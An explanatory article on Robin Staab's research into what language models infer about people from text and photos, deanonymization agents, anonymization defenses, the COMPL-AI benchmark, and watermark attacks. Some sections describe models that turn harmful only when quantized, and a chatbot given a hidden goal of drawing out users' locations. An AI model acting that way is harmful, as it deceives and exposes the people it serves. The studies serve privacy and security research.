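# Robin Staab's research on what language models infer about people and how AI-text watermarks fail

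## Who is Robin Staab, and what do the studies test?

Robin Staab is a computer scientist who studies the privacy and security of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Staab is best known for showing that these programs can work out a stranger's age or location from ordinary comments that mention neither, and for helping to show that people can forge or remove the hidden marks meant to identify AI-written text. Most of this work comes from Martin Vechev's Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university.

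Staab studied computer science at ETH Zurich, earning a bachelor's degree (2016–2020) and a master's (2020–2023), and spent five months in 2021 as a machine-learning engineering intern at the software-security company Snyk. Staab won the 2023 Willi Studer Prize for the best master's degree in the subject and began a PhD under Vechev in July 2023. These details come from Staab's profile page as of April 2024. Staab was still publishing with Vechev in May 2026, when both co-wrote *Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the security of compressed models.

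Staab's work is mostly collaborative. The author index *Robin Staab* lists at least 28 publications between 2021 and 2025, including preprints and a dataset. Computer scientists usually list the person who did most of the work first and the supervisor last. By that convention, Staab had led three papers by July 2025, according to the bibliography dblp's *Robin Staab*: "Beyond Memorization", on what models can infer about people; "Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers", on rewriting text so that it reveals less; and "From Principle to Practice", on collecting less personal data. Nikola Jovanović led "Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models", with Staab second of three authors, and Thibaud Gloaguen led four later papers on watermarks. The oldest entries, from Staab's student years, are also collaborations, on proving that a neural network behaves as specified and on private data that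 leaks while several parties train a model together.

### Tokens, memorization and inference

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token it knows. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, write this as p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁), the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones. After "The train to Bern leaves from platform", a model might give "4" a probability of 0.2, "7" a little less, and "banana" almost nothing. The software then draws one token from this weighted list, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Because of the draw, the same question can produce different answers. (The draw is also where a watermark goes in: the provider tilts the odds in a secret pattern.)

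Developers set the probabilities by training the model to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. This creates two privacy problems. The first is memorization, where the model repeats passages from its training data. If a person's name and email address appeared together on a web page, the name alone may make the address the most likely continuation. The second is inference, where the model combines clues in a text it is given. Suppose a commenter complains about trams on the Monday when the city burns its snowman, but doesn't name the city. Anyone who knows Swiss customs can identify it as Zurich, and a model trained on text about the festival can too, even if it has no record of the commenter.

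Deleting a person's data from the training collection helps against memorization but not against inference. Most privacy research has nonetheless focused on other risks. Help Net Security's *Most AI privacy research looks the wrong way* describes a review, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Northeastern universities, of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy published between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 92 percent dealt with leaks of training data or with protecting what people type directly into a chatbot. The remaining 8 percent covered inference and several other risks.

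### Testing a claim against an attacker

Security researchers begin with a threat model, which describes what an attacker knows, can access and wants. For the commenter in Zurich, the attacker might be a stalker who has a handful of public comments and a subscription to a commercial chatbot, and who wants to find the commenter's location. Researchers need a threat model because no system is secure against every attacker. A watermark that holds up against someone who sees one marked paragraph may fail against someone who can ask the model thousands of questions and study the answers.

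Staab's best-known papers each test a claim that people rely on, for example that comments are private because they state no personal facts, or that a model is safe because it passed its tests. Staab and colleagues specify an attacker with realistic access, build the attack and measure how often it works. A working attack refutes the claim for anyone who faces that sort of attacker, but a failed one proves little, since someone may later build a better attack. Success in the laboratory also doesn't show how many people are carrying out the attack in the world.

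### Models that change when compressed

A language model is stored as a file of billions of numbers, called parameters. Quantization stores those numbers at lower precision, which shrinks the file and lets the model run on cheaper hardware. Users expect the quantized version to behave much like the original.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, showed that an attacker can deliberately break this expectation. Staab was the third of five authors. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a model that behaves well at full precision and waits for users to compress it, which brings out the harmful behavior. They demonstrated models that wrote insecure code, inserted content of the attacker's choosing, or refused ordinary requests. Such an attacker could reach millions of users through Hugging Face, a website where people share models.

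That paper dealt with fairly simple ways of rounding the numbers. In *Mind the Gap*, presented in July 2025, Egashira, Staab and colleagues found that the more complicated rounding used in GGUF, a common file format for compressed models, does not stop an attacker either. They tested three models across nine GGUF variants. The gap in harmful behavior between the compressed and the original model was 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for inserted content and 30.1 for refusals. In 2026, *Widening the Gap* extended the finding to other popular compression methods, including AWQ and GPTQ, on which earlier attacks had failed.

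Approval of a model's full-precision release does not carry over to compressed copies. A company that installs a compressed copy needs to test that copy, and to test again if it switches formats. A model-sharing site that screens only the original upload can also miss problems that appear in compressed copies.

People also modify downloaded models in ways other than compression. Swiss AI, a joint program of ETH Zurich and its sister university EPFL, lists 2025 papers co-authored by Staab on pruning (deleting parameters to save memory) and fine-tuning (training a model further for a special purpose) in its *Publications & Preprints*. Like the compression work, these papers examine how a model can turn harmful after a routine modification. In all of these studies, the researchers did the tampering themselves, so the results show that the attack is feasible but not whether anyone has used it.

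### COMPL-AI: from legal text to test score

COMPL-AI tests language models against the requirements of the EU AI Act. Guldimann and Spiridonov are joint first authors of the twelve-author paper, which lists Staab as one of six lead authors. ETH Zurich built COMPL-AI with the company LatticeFlow AI and the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, which announced the release on October 16, 2024 (INSAIT, 2024).

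The law is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education or critical infrastructure, and for general-purpose models, including large language models. The duties rest on six principles, which lawmakers kept broad to leave judges some discretion. That breadth makes the principles hard for engineers to use. For example, one calls for "appropriate traceability and explainability" without specifying how much is appropriate or how to measure it.

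Guldimann and colleagues turned legal duties into measurable tests in stages. For example, Article 50(1) requires providers to design systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI. From this the researchers derived a technical requirement that they call "Disclosure of AI Presence". They then built a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. It has 74 invented scenarios with yes-or-no questions, some straightforward and some deliberately misleading, and in each the model has to deny being human. The score is the share of correct denials. Claude 3 Opus and two of Meta's Llama models scored 1.00, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.59, and Yi-34B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), scored 0.36.

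The article puts a duty on the provider of a whole system, while the benchmark tests only the model, which is one component of it. A customer-service page with a clear AI disclosure banner could satisfy the article even if its model would claim to be human when pressed. A model that always answers honestly when asked whether it is an AI still doesn't inform a customer who doesn't ask. The benchmark is therefore relevant to the duty but doesn't show whether a provider has met it.

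The researchers ran up to 23 benchmarks on each of twelve models, nine open-weight and three closed, all from 2023 and 2024 and long since superseded. Each benchmark gives a score from 0 to 1. The researchers could not turn the principle of human oversight into a requirement they could test on a model alone, which left five principles.

| Principle | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | 0.40 (Mistral-7B) | 0.83 (GPT-4 Turbo) |
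| Privacy and data governance | 0.99 (several) | 1.00 (several) |
| Transparency | 0.46 (Yi-34B) | 0.71 (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 0.58 (Llama 2-7B) | 0.68 (three models) |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 0.96 (two models) | 0.99 (Claude 3 Opus) |

Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84. Small, older models did badly when the researchers misspelled or paraphrased questions, and every model did poorly on fairness. Qwen1.5-72B scored a respectable 0.71 on capabilities but had the lowest fairness score, 0.37, so general ability did not guarantee good results elsewhere. Guldimann and colleagues attribute these weaknesses to developers' focus on capability, which seems plausible, although their data cannot rule out other explanations.

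The totals are plain averages, so they need careful reading. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.71 for transparency averages 0.89 on capabilities, 0.98 on interpretability, 0.97 on disclosure and zero on traceability, the requirement that software can recognize a model's output as artificial. All twelve models scored zero on traceability because none came with a built-in watermark. Under a law, a provider cannot make up for neglecting one duty by doing well on three others. Small differences between models also mean little, because some scores for the closed models come from their developers' own reports and the averages leave out any benchmark that the researchers could not run.

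Guldimann and colleagues say that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that its results carry no legal weight. When they wrote, no official standard defined a sufficient score, so 0.84 was neither a pass nor a fail. Some duties, including explainability, had no usable test. They concluded that none of the twelve models fully complied with the Act, mainly because developers had not disclosed enough about their training data and methods. They added that a developer might show better compliance by giving regulators information it keeps from the public.

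Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, nevertheless welcomed both the study and the testing platform, according to Tech Monitor. By March 2026, *COMPL-AI*, the software's public repository from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, offered a leaderboard of results. The 2024 paper explicitly did not aim to rank models, and a ranking makes it easier to mistake a high score for a legal finding.

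The near-perfect privacy scores are the least informative part of the table. To test privacy, Guldimann and colleagues gave each model some context, such as a name, and checked whether it produced the matching private detail, such as an email address. Every model scored 1. The researchers attribute this to the test. They didn't have the developers' training data, so they had to guess which people to ask about, and they call the resulting benchmarks largely ineffective. The test also covers only memorization, so a model could score 1 and still identify the commenter's city from the mention of a burning snowman.

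## How much can a language model infer about a person?

In *Beyond Memorization*, a year before COMPL-AI, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) measured how well language models can work out facts about a writer from ordinary comments, a task known as attribute inference. COMPL-AI's privacy test did not cover this ability.

Their leading example is a complaint about a commute. The writer always gets stuck at a "nasty intersection" while "waiting for a hook turn". A hook turn, which crosses traffic from the far lane, is particularly common in Melbourne. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, placed the writer in Melbourne, citing the hook turn. Two further remarks, about a bra size and about watching *Twin Peaks* after school, pointed to a woman in her late forties.

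A patient human reader could have worked this out too. The researchers were worried that an attacker could now do it in bulk, by collecting comments from a forum, pasting each person's comments into the same prompt and saving the answers. Earlier software for profiling authors needed a labeled training set for each attribute, while a commercial chatbot needs none. A few attributes can also be enough to identify someone. Staab and colleagues cite the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that location, gender and date of birth are enough to single out half of the US population.

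### The Reddit experiment

Existing datasets mostly covered only age and gender, so the researchers built their own from Reddit, a discussion site where most people post under pseudonyms. Their dataset has 520 randomly sampled profiles with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. The eight attributes are age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status.

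Reddit doesn't record these facts, so two of the researchers spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and writing down what they could infer. They did this themselves to avoid passing personal data to contractors. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for certainty and for difficulty. A comment that says "I am 19 years old" has a difficulty of 1. At difficulty 4, a Swiss commenter mentions obligatory "RS" before university, and a reader who looks up Swiss military service can infer that the commenter is probably a man. At difficulty 5, a commenter grew up near ancient ruins, half of which are now in the British Museum, and so probably lives in Athens.

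The researchers then tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In the prompt, they proposed a "guessing game" and asked for step-by-step reasoning and three ranked guesses per attribute. The models received only the comments and their dates. The human labelers also saw which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for hard cases.

GPT-4's first guess was correct for 85.5 percent of the 1,066 labels that the researchers scored, and one of its three guesses was correct for 95.2 percent. First-guess accuracy was 86.2 percent for location and ranged from 62.5 percent for income, which had only 40 labels, to 97.8 percent for sex. Larger models generally did better. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51 percent and the largest 66 percent. These scores date from 2023, and much stronger models have since replaced all nine that the researchers tested.

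GPT-4 processed the whole dataset in 27.5 minutes for about $20. At $20 an hour, the human labeling would have cost about $2,250. The researchers estimate that GPT-4 was about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster, though the speed figure depends on running eight requests at once.

### What the 85 percent measures

The labels are unverified human judgments, so the 85.5 percent is how often GPT-4 agreed with a researcher who had read the same comments. If a commenter lied about their age and fooled both, GPT-4's guess counted as correct. To check the labels, the researchers labeled about a quarter of the dataset a second time. Where both labelers were fairly certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels, and GPT-4's accuracy on those 222 was 92.7 percent. Some of its apparent errors may therefore reflect doubtful labels, although two labelers can agree and both be wrong.

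The choice of which labels to score also favored the models. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible facts, but the researchers scored only the 1,066 (about a quarter) for which a labeler felt at least "quite certain". The rest had no answer key, so the experiment can't show how often a model would guess wrongly about people who had revealed little.

The comments came from 381 forums that the researchers chose as likely to reveal personal attributes, such as forums for particular cities, professions and age groups. GPT-4 proposed the list and a person filtered it. The goal in the labeling instructions was also to curate profiles that contained personal information. For these reasons, 85.5 percent is not the chance of correctly profiling a random internet user.

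Many of the labels were easy to work out. Of the 1,184 labels before the certainty filter, 311 were for facts that the commenter had stated outright, and another 561 were for facts that followed easily, as when someone mentions "my wife". Only 89 were at the two levels that allowed a web search. The Melbourne example is much subtler than the typical case. The easy labels weaken the result as evidence of clever inference more than as evidence of a privacy risk, since a stalker gains just as much from a fact that someone mentioned once, years ago, among hundreds of comments.

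Accuracy figures also need a simple baseline, because a coin toss between male and female is right half the time. The appendices compare GPT-4 with baselines on other data. On tweets by equal numbers of men and women, GPT-4 identified the author's sex in 1,715 of 1,900 cases, or 90.2 percent. The best comparable system in a 2018 competition scored 82.2 percent on a different sample. On US census records, GPT-4 predicted birthplace, income and sex nearly as well as classifiers trained on about 100,000 records. In both tests, it did clearly better than chance without task-specific training.

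These Reddit comments might also have been in the models' training data. To test for this, the researchers gave the models the beginning of each of the 720 longer comments and compared their continuations with the real next 50 tokens. The close matches were text that appears all over the web, such as well-known jokes and website addresses. Word-for-word memorization is therefore an unlikely explanation of the results for the models tested. The check did not cover short comments, and the researchers could not run it on Anthropic's models.

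### A chatbot that asks the questions

In the Reddit experiment, the attacker can only use what people have already written. Staab and colleagues also considered an attacker who runs a chatbot and can steer the conversation. This attacker gives the chatbot a public task, such as being good company, and a hidden one, such as finding out where the user lives. In each round, the chatbot writes private notes on what it has learned, then a friendly reply designed to draw out more.

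The researchers had GPT-4 play both the chatbot and its users, because tricking real people into revealing personal facts would have raised serious ethical concerns. They gave the simulated users 20 invented profiles and told them not to reveal their location, age or sex directly. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were correct 59.2 percent of the time overall, with 60.3 percent accuracy for location, 49.6 percent for age and 67.9 percent for sex.

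One simulated user was a 31-year-old male software engineer in Zurich. The chatbot pretended to live in Toronto and brought up winter festivals, and the user mentioned alpine peaks, fondue and Christmas markets. In its private notes, the chatbot narrowed his location to a mountainous part of Europe. It also correctly guessed that the user was male, partly from a stereotype, because he cleared snow from his driveway.

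The simulation shows that a model could carry out the hidden task, but not how real people would respond. The instructions also told the simulated users to give specific answers that strongly reflected their profiles, which made the chatbot's task easier. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues later studied how users respond in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. Deliberately malicious chatbots got users to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information, according to King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025). That figure measures how much people disclosed, not how accurately a model guessed.

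### How companies and the press responded

Before publication, Staab and colleagues contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google and gave them access to the data. They report that an "active discussion" followed but do not describe any resulting change to a product. Anthropic answered press questions by pointing to its privacy policy, under which it does not harvest or sell personal information. That policy covers how Anthropic handles its own users' data and doesn't address the attacker in the Reddit experiment, an outsider who pastes in somebody else's comments.

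Vechev, Staab's supervisor, said, "It's not even clear how you fix this problem," according to AIPressRoom's *AI Chatbots Can Guess Your Personal Information From What You Type*. Florian Tramèr, a computer security professor at ETH Zurich who did not co-write the paper, said the paper raised questions about how much people leak about themselves where they expect anonymity, as Gizmodo's *ChatGPT can infer personal details from anonymous text* (2023) reported.

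Some coverage blurred what the researchers had tested. Business Insider's *Your friendly AI chatbot could know a lot about you* (2023) listed race among the attributes that AI could accurately guess from what people type. The researchers tested race only in the census test, where GPT-4 worked from data such as income and citizenship status, and did not include it among the eight attributes in the Reddit experiment.

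According to Staab's profile page, the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted the paper in 2024 as a spotlight, a distinction for selected papers.

### Repeating the test with invented people

Staab and colleagues kept the Reddit dataset private to protect the people in it, so outsiders could not rerun the main experiment. They released 525 synthetic examples, but these came from one-on-one exchanges and did not read much like forum posts. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024), Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues built a more realistic replacement, SynthPAI.

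They used GPT-4 to invent 300 people, each with a writing style and values for the same eight attributes. Language models playing these people joined discussion threads, choosing topics that suited them and replying to one another. The researchers instructed the models to let each person's background show without stating it. This produced 7,823 comments in 103 threads. When 40 volunteers tried to tell these comments from real Reddit comments, they were right 51.9 percent of the time, hardly better than chance.

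Because the researchers had invented the people, they could check the human labels against the true answers, which they could not do with the Reddit data. The labels were correct only 83 percent of the time. The error rate on Reddit may differ, but the result is a good reason not to treat human labels as fact. The final dataset keeps 1,110 labels, all of them correct, so it too leaves out the people whom readers misjudged.

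Yukhymenko and colleagues repeated the main experiment with 18 models, and GPT-4 again came first, with 76 percent. Scores were about ten percentage points lower than on the Reddit data, but the models that did better on that data also did better here. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to the absence of comments in which people simply state their age and city, as real people sometimes do. GPT-4 generated the profiles that it later had to guess, so its score may partly reflect its own stereotypes. But models from several companies ranked consistently across the two datasets, which suggests that stereotypes don't fully explain the result.

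### Photographs without people in them

In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024), Tömekçe, Vero, Staab and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can profile someone from a picture of a room. In one example, GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that reads images, recognized a Green Bay Packers logo on a dormitory wall and inferred that the occupant lived in Wisconsin.

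The researchers collected photographs from Reddit, favoring those without people, and labeled what they could infer from each image alone. They then read the last 100 comments by the person who posted it and dropped any label the comments contradicted, which left 554 labels. This check is better than the one in the text study, though it still relies on what people say about themselves. Of the seven models tested, GPT-4V did best, with 77.6 percent accuracy, and the open-weight model CogAgent-VQA reached 66.4 percent. On images that showed no part of a person, GPT-4V still scored 76.4 percent.

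GPT-4's accuracy can be compared across the three studies (in percent, with GPT-4V for the photographs):

| Attribute | Reddit comments | Synthetic comments | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8 | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| Place of birth | 92.7 | 88.0 | not tested |
| Relationship status | 91.5 | 79.2 | 69.2 |
| Location | 86.2 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Age | 78.3 | 69.4 | 74.4 |
| Occupation | 71.6 | 73.9 | 77.4 |
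| Education | 67.8 | 73.0 | 77.8 |
| Income | 62.5 | 66.7 | 46.3 |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because the scoring rules differ and some photograph scores are based on about 30 labels. The 87.0 percent for location also counts answers that named only the right country. Accuracy was 58.4 percent when the label gave a city or state and the model had to match it.

Letting the model zoom in raised that stricter score by 6.5 percentage points. The model marked up to three regions that looked informative but were too small to read, and software enlarged them and sent them back. In one kitchen photograph, the enlarged region showed a Colorado tax form. GPT-4V processed the set in five minutes for $12, while the human labeling took 40 hours and cost about $1,400. *Who Can See Through You?* (2025), a paper on defenses, cites several studies in which vision-language models inferred locations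 and other private attributes from images.

### From attributes to names

Knowing that someone is a woman in her forties in Melbourne is not enough to identify her. By 2026, researchers were testing whether that last step could be done by agents, language models that can search the web and decide their own next steps.

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an agent a person's name and employer or university. The agent searches for public traces of that person and combines them into a profile. The researchers report that over 90 percent of the facts it found were accurate, and that it took under $3 and no more than ten minutes, which shows how far the price of a detailed profile has fallen. The accuracy figure isn't comparable to GPT-4's 85.5 percent, because the agent is given the person's identity and can search the web.

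Chen and colleagues also describe how scattered posts can expose a name. A student posts a conference acceptance email with the name blacked out and says the paper is their first. In another post, the student praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the student's city, which has only one university. Combined with these details, the conference's public list of accepted papers reveals the student's name.

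In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how often this sort of matching works. Tramèr, who commented on Staab's paper in 2023, is a co-author, and the researchers thank Staab for feedback. In their main test, the attacker has a person's LinkedIn profile and tries to find the same person's account on Hacker News, a technology forum.

A language model summarizes each account's posts as a short biography. Software converts each biography into a list of numbers, so that similar biographies get similar numbers, and retrieves the 100 closest to the LinkedIn profile. A second model picks the most likely match from the 100, and a stronger model checks that pairing and gives a confidence score. The attack outputs a match only if the score is high enough.

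Researchers grade such an attack on precision, the share of its matches that are correct, and recall, the share of findable people it matches correctly. At 90 percent precision, recall was 68.3 percent with 1,000 candidate accounts and 55.2 percent with about 89,000. At 99 percent precision, recall was 45.1 percent. An older technique, adapted from an attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, had a recall of 0.1 percent.

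These results also come from people who were unusually easy to identify. To know the right answers, the researchers chose Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, then removed names, links and other direct identifiers. People who share their identity openly probably reveal more in their comments than people who hide it, so Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high. They argue that precision should be less affected, because a well-calibrated attack can return no name when the evidence is weak.

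Every LinkedIn profile in the test also had a matching account, which a real attacker couldn't assume. In a separate Reddit test, the researchers estimated that recall at 90 percent precision would be about 9 percent if only one person in 10,000 had a match. Recall also depends on how much someone has posted. In a test that used only people's opinions of films, recall at the same precision rose from 3.1 percent for people who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts to 48.1 percent for those who had mentioned ten or more.

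Lermen and colleagues also tested an agent on interviews that Anthropic had published after partly redacting them to protect participants' identities. The interviews were with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and 33 of the scientists had discussed their past research. The agent proposed names for 11 of those 33. The researchers checked the matches by hand and judged nine correct, but could not fully verify them.

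## What protects people against such inference?

In "Beyond Memorization", Staab and colleagues tested two existing defenses against attribute inference and found that neither worked well. Writers can run their comments through anonymization software before posting them, or companies can train their chatbots to refuse requests to profile strangers.

### Removing the obvious details

The researchers ran the Reddit comments through Microsoft's Azure Language Service, a commercial tool they set to replace names, places, dates, ages, numbers, organizations, events and similar items with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell only from about 86 percent to about 55 percent, even though the tool was supposed to remove every location.

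The drop depended on how hard the fact had been to infer in the first place (accuracy in percent, on the attributes that the tool covers):

| Difficulty | Original comments | After Azure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (stated outright) | 85.0 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 78.2 | 59.2 |
| 3 | 77.9 | 64.2 |
| 4 (may need a web search) | 84.2 | 52.6 |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2 | 61.5 |

Accuracy fell by 41.1 points on the easiest facts and by 7.7 on the hardest (level 5). The anonymization tool removes a city's name but can miss clues to it. For example, one commenter described walking over to see "this left shark thing" live after final exams, which refers to the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona. The drop generally shrank as the facts got harder, but level 4 was an exception because those facts often depend on a name that a reader has to look up, such as a local event, and the tool deletes names. The level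 5 figure is unreliable because it reflects a difference of one answer, from nine correct out of 13 before anonymization to eight after.

### Relying on the chatbot to refuse

In 2023, Meta's and OpenAI's models refused none of the profiling requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8 percent, and Google's refused 10.7 percent. Google's figure probably overstates how well its models protect privacy, because many of the refused requests involved comments on sensitive topics such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different filter.

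The evidence on whether newer models refuse these requests is indirect. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) write, citing earlier work, that the requests look harmless and don't trigger refusals. In their own tests on synthetic comments, GPT-4o answered correctly 71.2 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.4 percent. A refusal would have counted as a wrong answer, so neither model can have refused much more than three requests in ten. Newer models have since replaced both, and how often the strongest chatbots of late 2026 refuse is an open question.

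Yan and colleagues also found a way for writers to provoke a refusal. Their software searches for tokens that, added to the end of a comment, make a model start its answer with words such as "I cannot". On a small Llama 2 model, this cut accuracy from 53.7 to 1.7 percent. The search needs access to the model's token probabilities, so the researchers could not apply it to GPT-4o or Gemini. An attacker who noticed the odd ending could delete it.

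### Editing by hand

That leaves writers to protect themselves. To test how well people can do this, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, had 240 US adults each read four short synthetic comments and judge which of eight attributes a model could infer. Participants recognized the exposed attribute 48 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for random guessing. They did best on location, at 67 percent, and worst on occupation, at 21 percent.

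The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the comment to hide it. The rewrites worked 28 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for ChatGPT given the same information. Most participants paraphrased, which often left the clue in place. Making the clue vaguer or cutting it usually worked better. One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT changed the building to "a famous palace", and a model could still identify Munich. A participant changed the building to a "local ghost story spot" and the monarch to an executed man, and the model could no longer identify the city. Real commenters would probably do worse than these participants, because nobody tells them which attribute they are giving away.

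### Adversarial anonymization

*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of inference to protect writers. Its method, adversarial anonymization, alternates between two model calls. In the first, a model acts as the attacker, guessing the writer's attributes from the text and explaining its reasoning. In the second, a model receives the text and those guesses, and deletes the words that led to them or makes them less specific. The process repeats on the new text until the attacker can infer nothing more or the user's limit on rounds is reached.

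In an invented example, someone comments, "Missed the last cable car from Powell Street and had to walk home in the fog. In July!" In round one, the attacker guesses San Francisco from the cable car and the street name. The rewriter changes the comment to "Missed my last ride and had to walk home in the fog. In July!" In round two, the attacker still guesses San Francisco, which is known for its summer fog. The rewriter changes the comment to "Missed my last ride and had to walk home in miserable weather." The attacker can no longer infer the city, so the loop stops, but the comment has lost its joke about the July fog. Azure would probably have masked the street and the month and left the cable car.

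Staab and colleagues tested adversarial anonymization on 426 of the Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 as the final attacker. GPT-4 was right 86.7 percent of the time on the original comments, 66.3 percent after Azure anonymized them and 41.6 percent after five rounds of the method. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments without the attacker's guesses, five rounds gave less privacy than two rounds with them.

Specific details disappeared much faster than general ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city in 1.3 percent of cases, compared with 24.6 percent after Azure, but it still got the country right in 46.1 percent. Some of its remaining correct guesses came from stereotypes. A model that reads a comment about shades of lipstick will guess that the writer is a woman even if nothing else suggests it. The researchers leave open whether such a comment counts as anonymous.

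They also asked 50 people to rate 200 synthetic comments, half anonymized by Azure and half by GPT-4. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's versions scored 0.89 for readability against Azure's 0.38, and 0.73 against 0.47 for keeping the original meaning. Raters would have used 93 percent of GPT-4's versions in an online conversation, and 37 percent of Azure's. GPT-4's versions lost some meaning as they became more private, with the score for meaning falling from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

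### Stronger attackers

Researchers can test adversarial anonymization only against the attackers they have, which is its main weakness. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable model, or someone with background knowledge about the writer, might still infer the hidden details. This matters more for public comments than for most secrets, because a comment anonymized today may stay online for years while models improve.

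Two papers from 2026 repeated the test with newer models on SynthPAI, the collection of comments by invented people. One is by Yan and colleagues, and the other is by Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*. The rows below differ in data and scoring, so the useful comparison is within each row (attacker's accuracy in percent):

| Attacker | Original | After Azure | After adversarial anonymization |
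|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Reddit comments | 86.7 | 66.3 | 41.6 (rewritten by GPT-4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SynthPAI | 67.5 | not tested | 43.9 (rewritten by GPT-4o) |
| GLM-5, SynthPAI | 62.0 | 61.0 | 36.5 (rewritten by Claude Haiku 4.5) |

The method still helps against newer attackers, although more than a third of the guesses succeed. Azure's tool gives almost no protection against GLM-5.

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh also found that a defense can fail against a stronger attacker. They trained a small model to anonymize text against a fixed attacker. In one version, they penalized the model only when that attacker guessed correctly. The model learned to disguise clues just enough to mislead that attacker, but GLM-5, a stronger one, could still use them. In another version, they penalized the model for every confident guess the attacker made, right or wrong, which pushed it to delete the clues.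 On a harder set of texts, GLM-5 guessed correctly 43.0 percent of the time against the first version and 37.7 percent against the second.

Using GPT-4 or Claude as an anonymizer means sending private text to the company that runs it. Staab and colleagues had found that Llama 3.1-70B, which people can run themselves, came close to GPT-4, but it needs powerful hardware. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) argues that the loop tends to ruin the text's usefulness when it runs on small local models. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh address these problems with a model that has about a ninth as many parameters as Llama 3.1-70B. It cut GLM-5's accuracy to 26.0 percent, though its rewrites kept less of the original meaning than Claude's did. The researchers warn users not to treat the output as a guarantee of anonymity.

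### A mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much a secret can change what a program produces. For any set of possible outputs, the probability of getting one of them with the secret present is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus a small allowance δ. When ε is close to zero, the output reveals almost nothing about the secret, however clever the reader is.

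*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) applies this to rewriting. Software first labels the sensitive words in a document. A language model then computes its next-token probabilities twice, once with those words visible and once with them hidden, and the software blends the two. Suppose "Zurich" has a probability of 0.60 with the city's name visible and 0.02 with it hidden. If the first version gets a weight of 5 percent, the blended probability is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 0.05. At every token, the software gives the first version the largest weight that keeps the blend within a set distance of the version with the words hidden.

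The guarantee covers only the labeled words. Thareja and colleagues assume that these words contain all the sensitive information, but this isn't true of the comments in Staab's studies. If the software doesn't label "hook turn", a clue to Melbourne, the rewritten text can repeat it. Adversarial anonymization can find such clues but provides no guarantee.

### Collecting less detail

Organizations also gather personal data through forms, and they can choose how much to ask. *From Principle to Practice* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2023) studies vertical data minimization, which means collecting less detail about each person, whereas horizontal minimization means collecting data about fewer people. For example, a vertically minimized form might ask for an age range instead of an exact age.

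In their procedure, an organization collects full records from a small group and uses them to choose the ranges. Everyone else gives only coarse answers, both for training the model and for later predictions. A breach at either stage can't expose an exact age the organization never collected. In one test, 3 percent of the data was enough to choose good ranges.

Their best method for choosing them, Privacy-aware Tree, repeatedly splits people into groups by one attribute at a time. It looks for splits that minimize

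The score (1 − α) × (how mixed each group is in the outcome) + α × (1 − how mixed each group is in personal attributes) is lower when people in each group have similar outcomes but varied personal attributes. A larger α gives more weight to the variety in personal attributes.

The outcome is whatever the organization wants to predict, such as whether someone has a job. A good group therefore contains people with the same outcome but different personal attributes. A higher α puts more weight on privacy.

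On US census records used to predict employment, the method reduced 196 possible answers across 16 attributes to 34. All ages from 20 to 63 became one range, and ten attributes, including race and ancestry, were unnecessary. The employment model's error rate rose by only 0.01. The error rate of an attacker trying to reconstruct the original answers rose from zero to 0.23, close to the 0.275 someone would get by always guessing the most common answer. The attacker therefore learned little from the coarse records beyond general statistics about the population.

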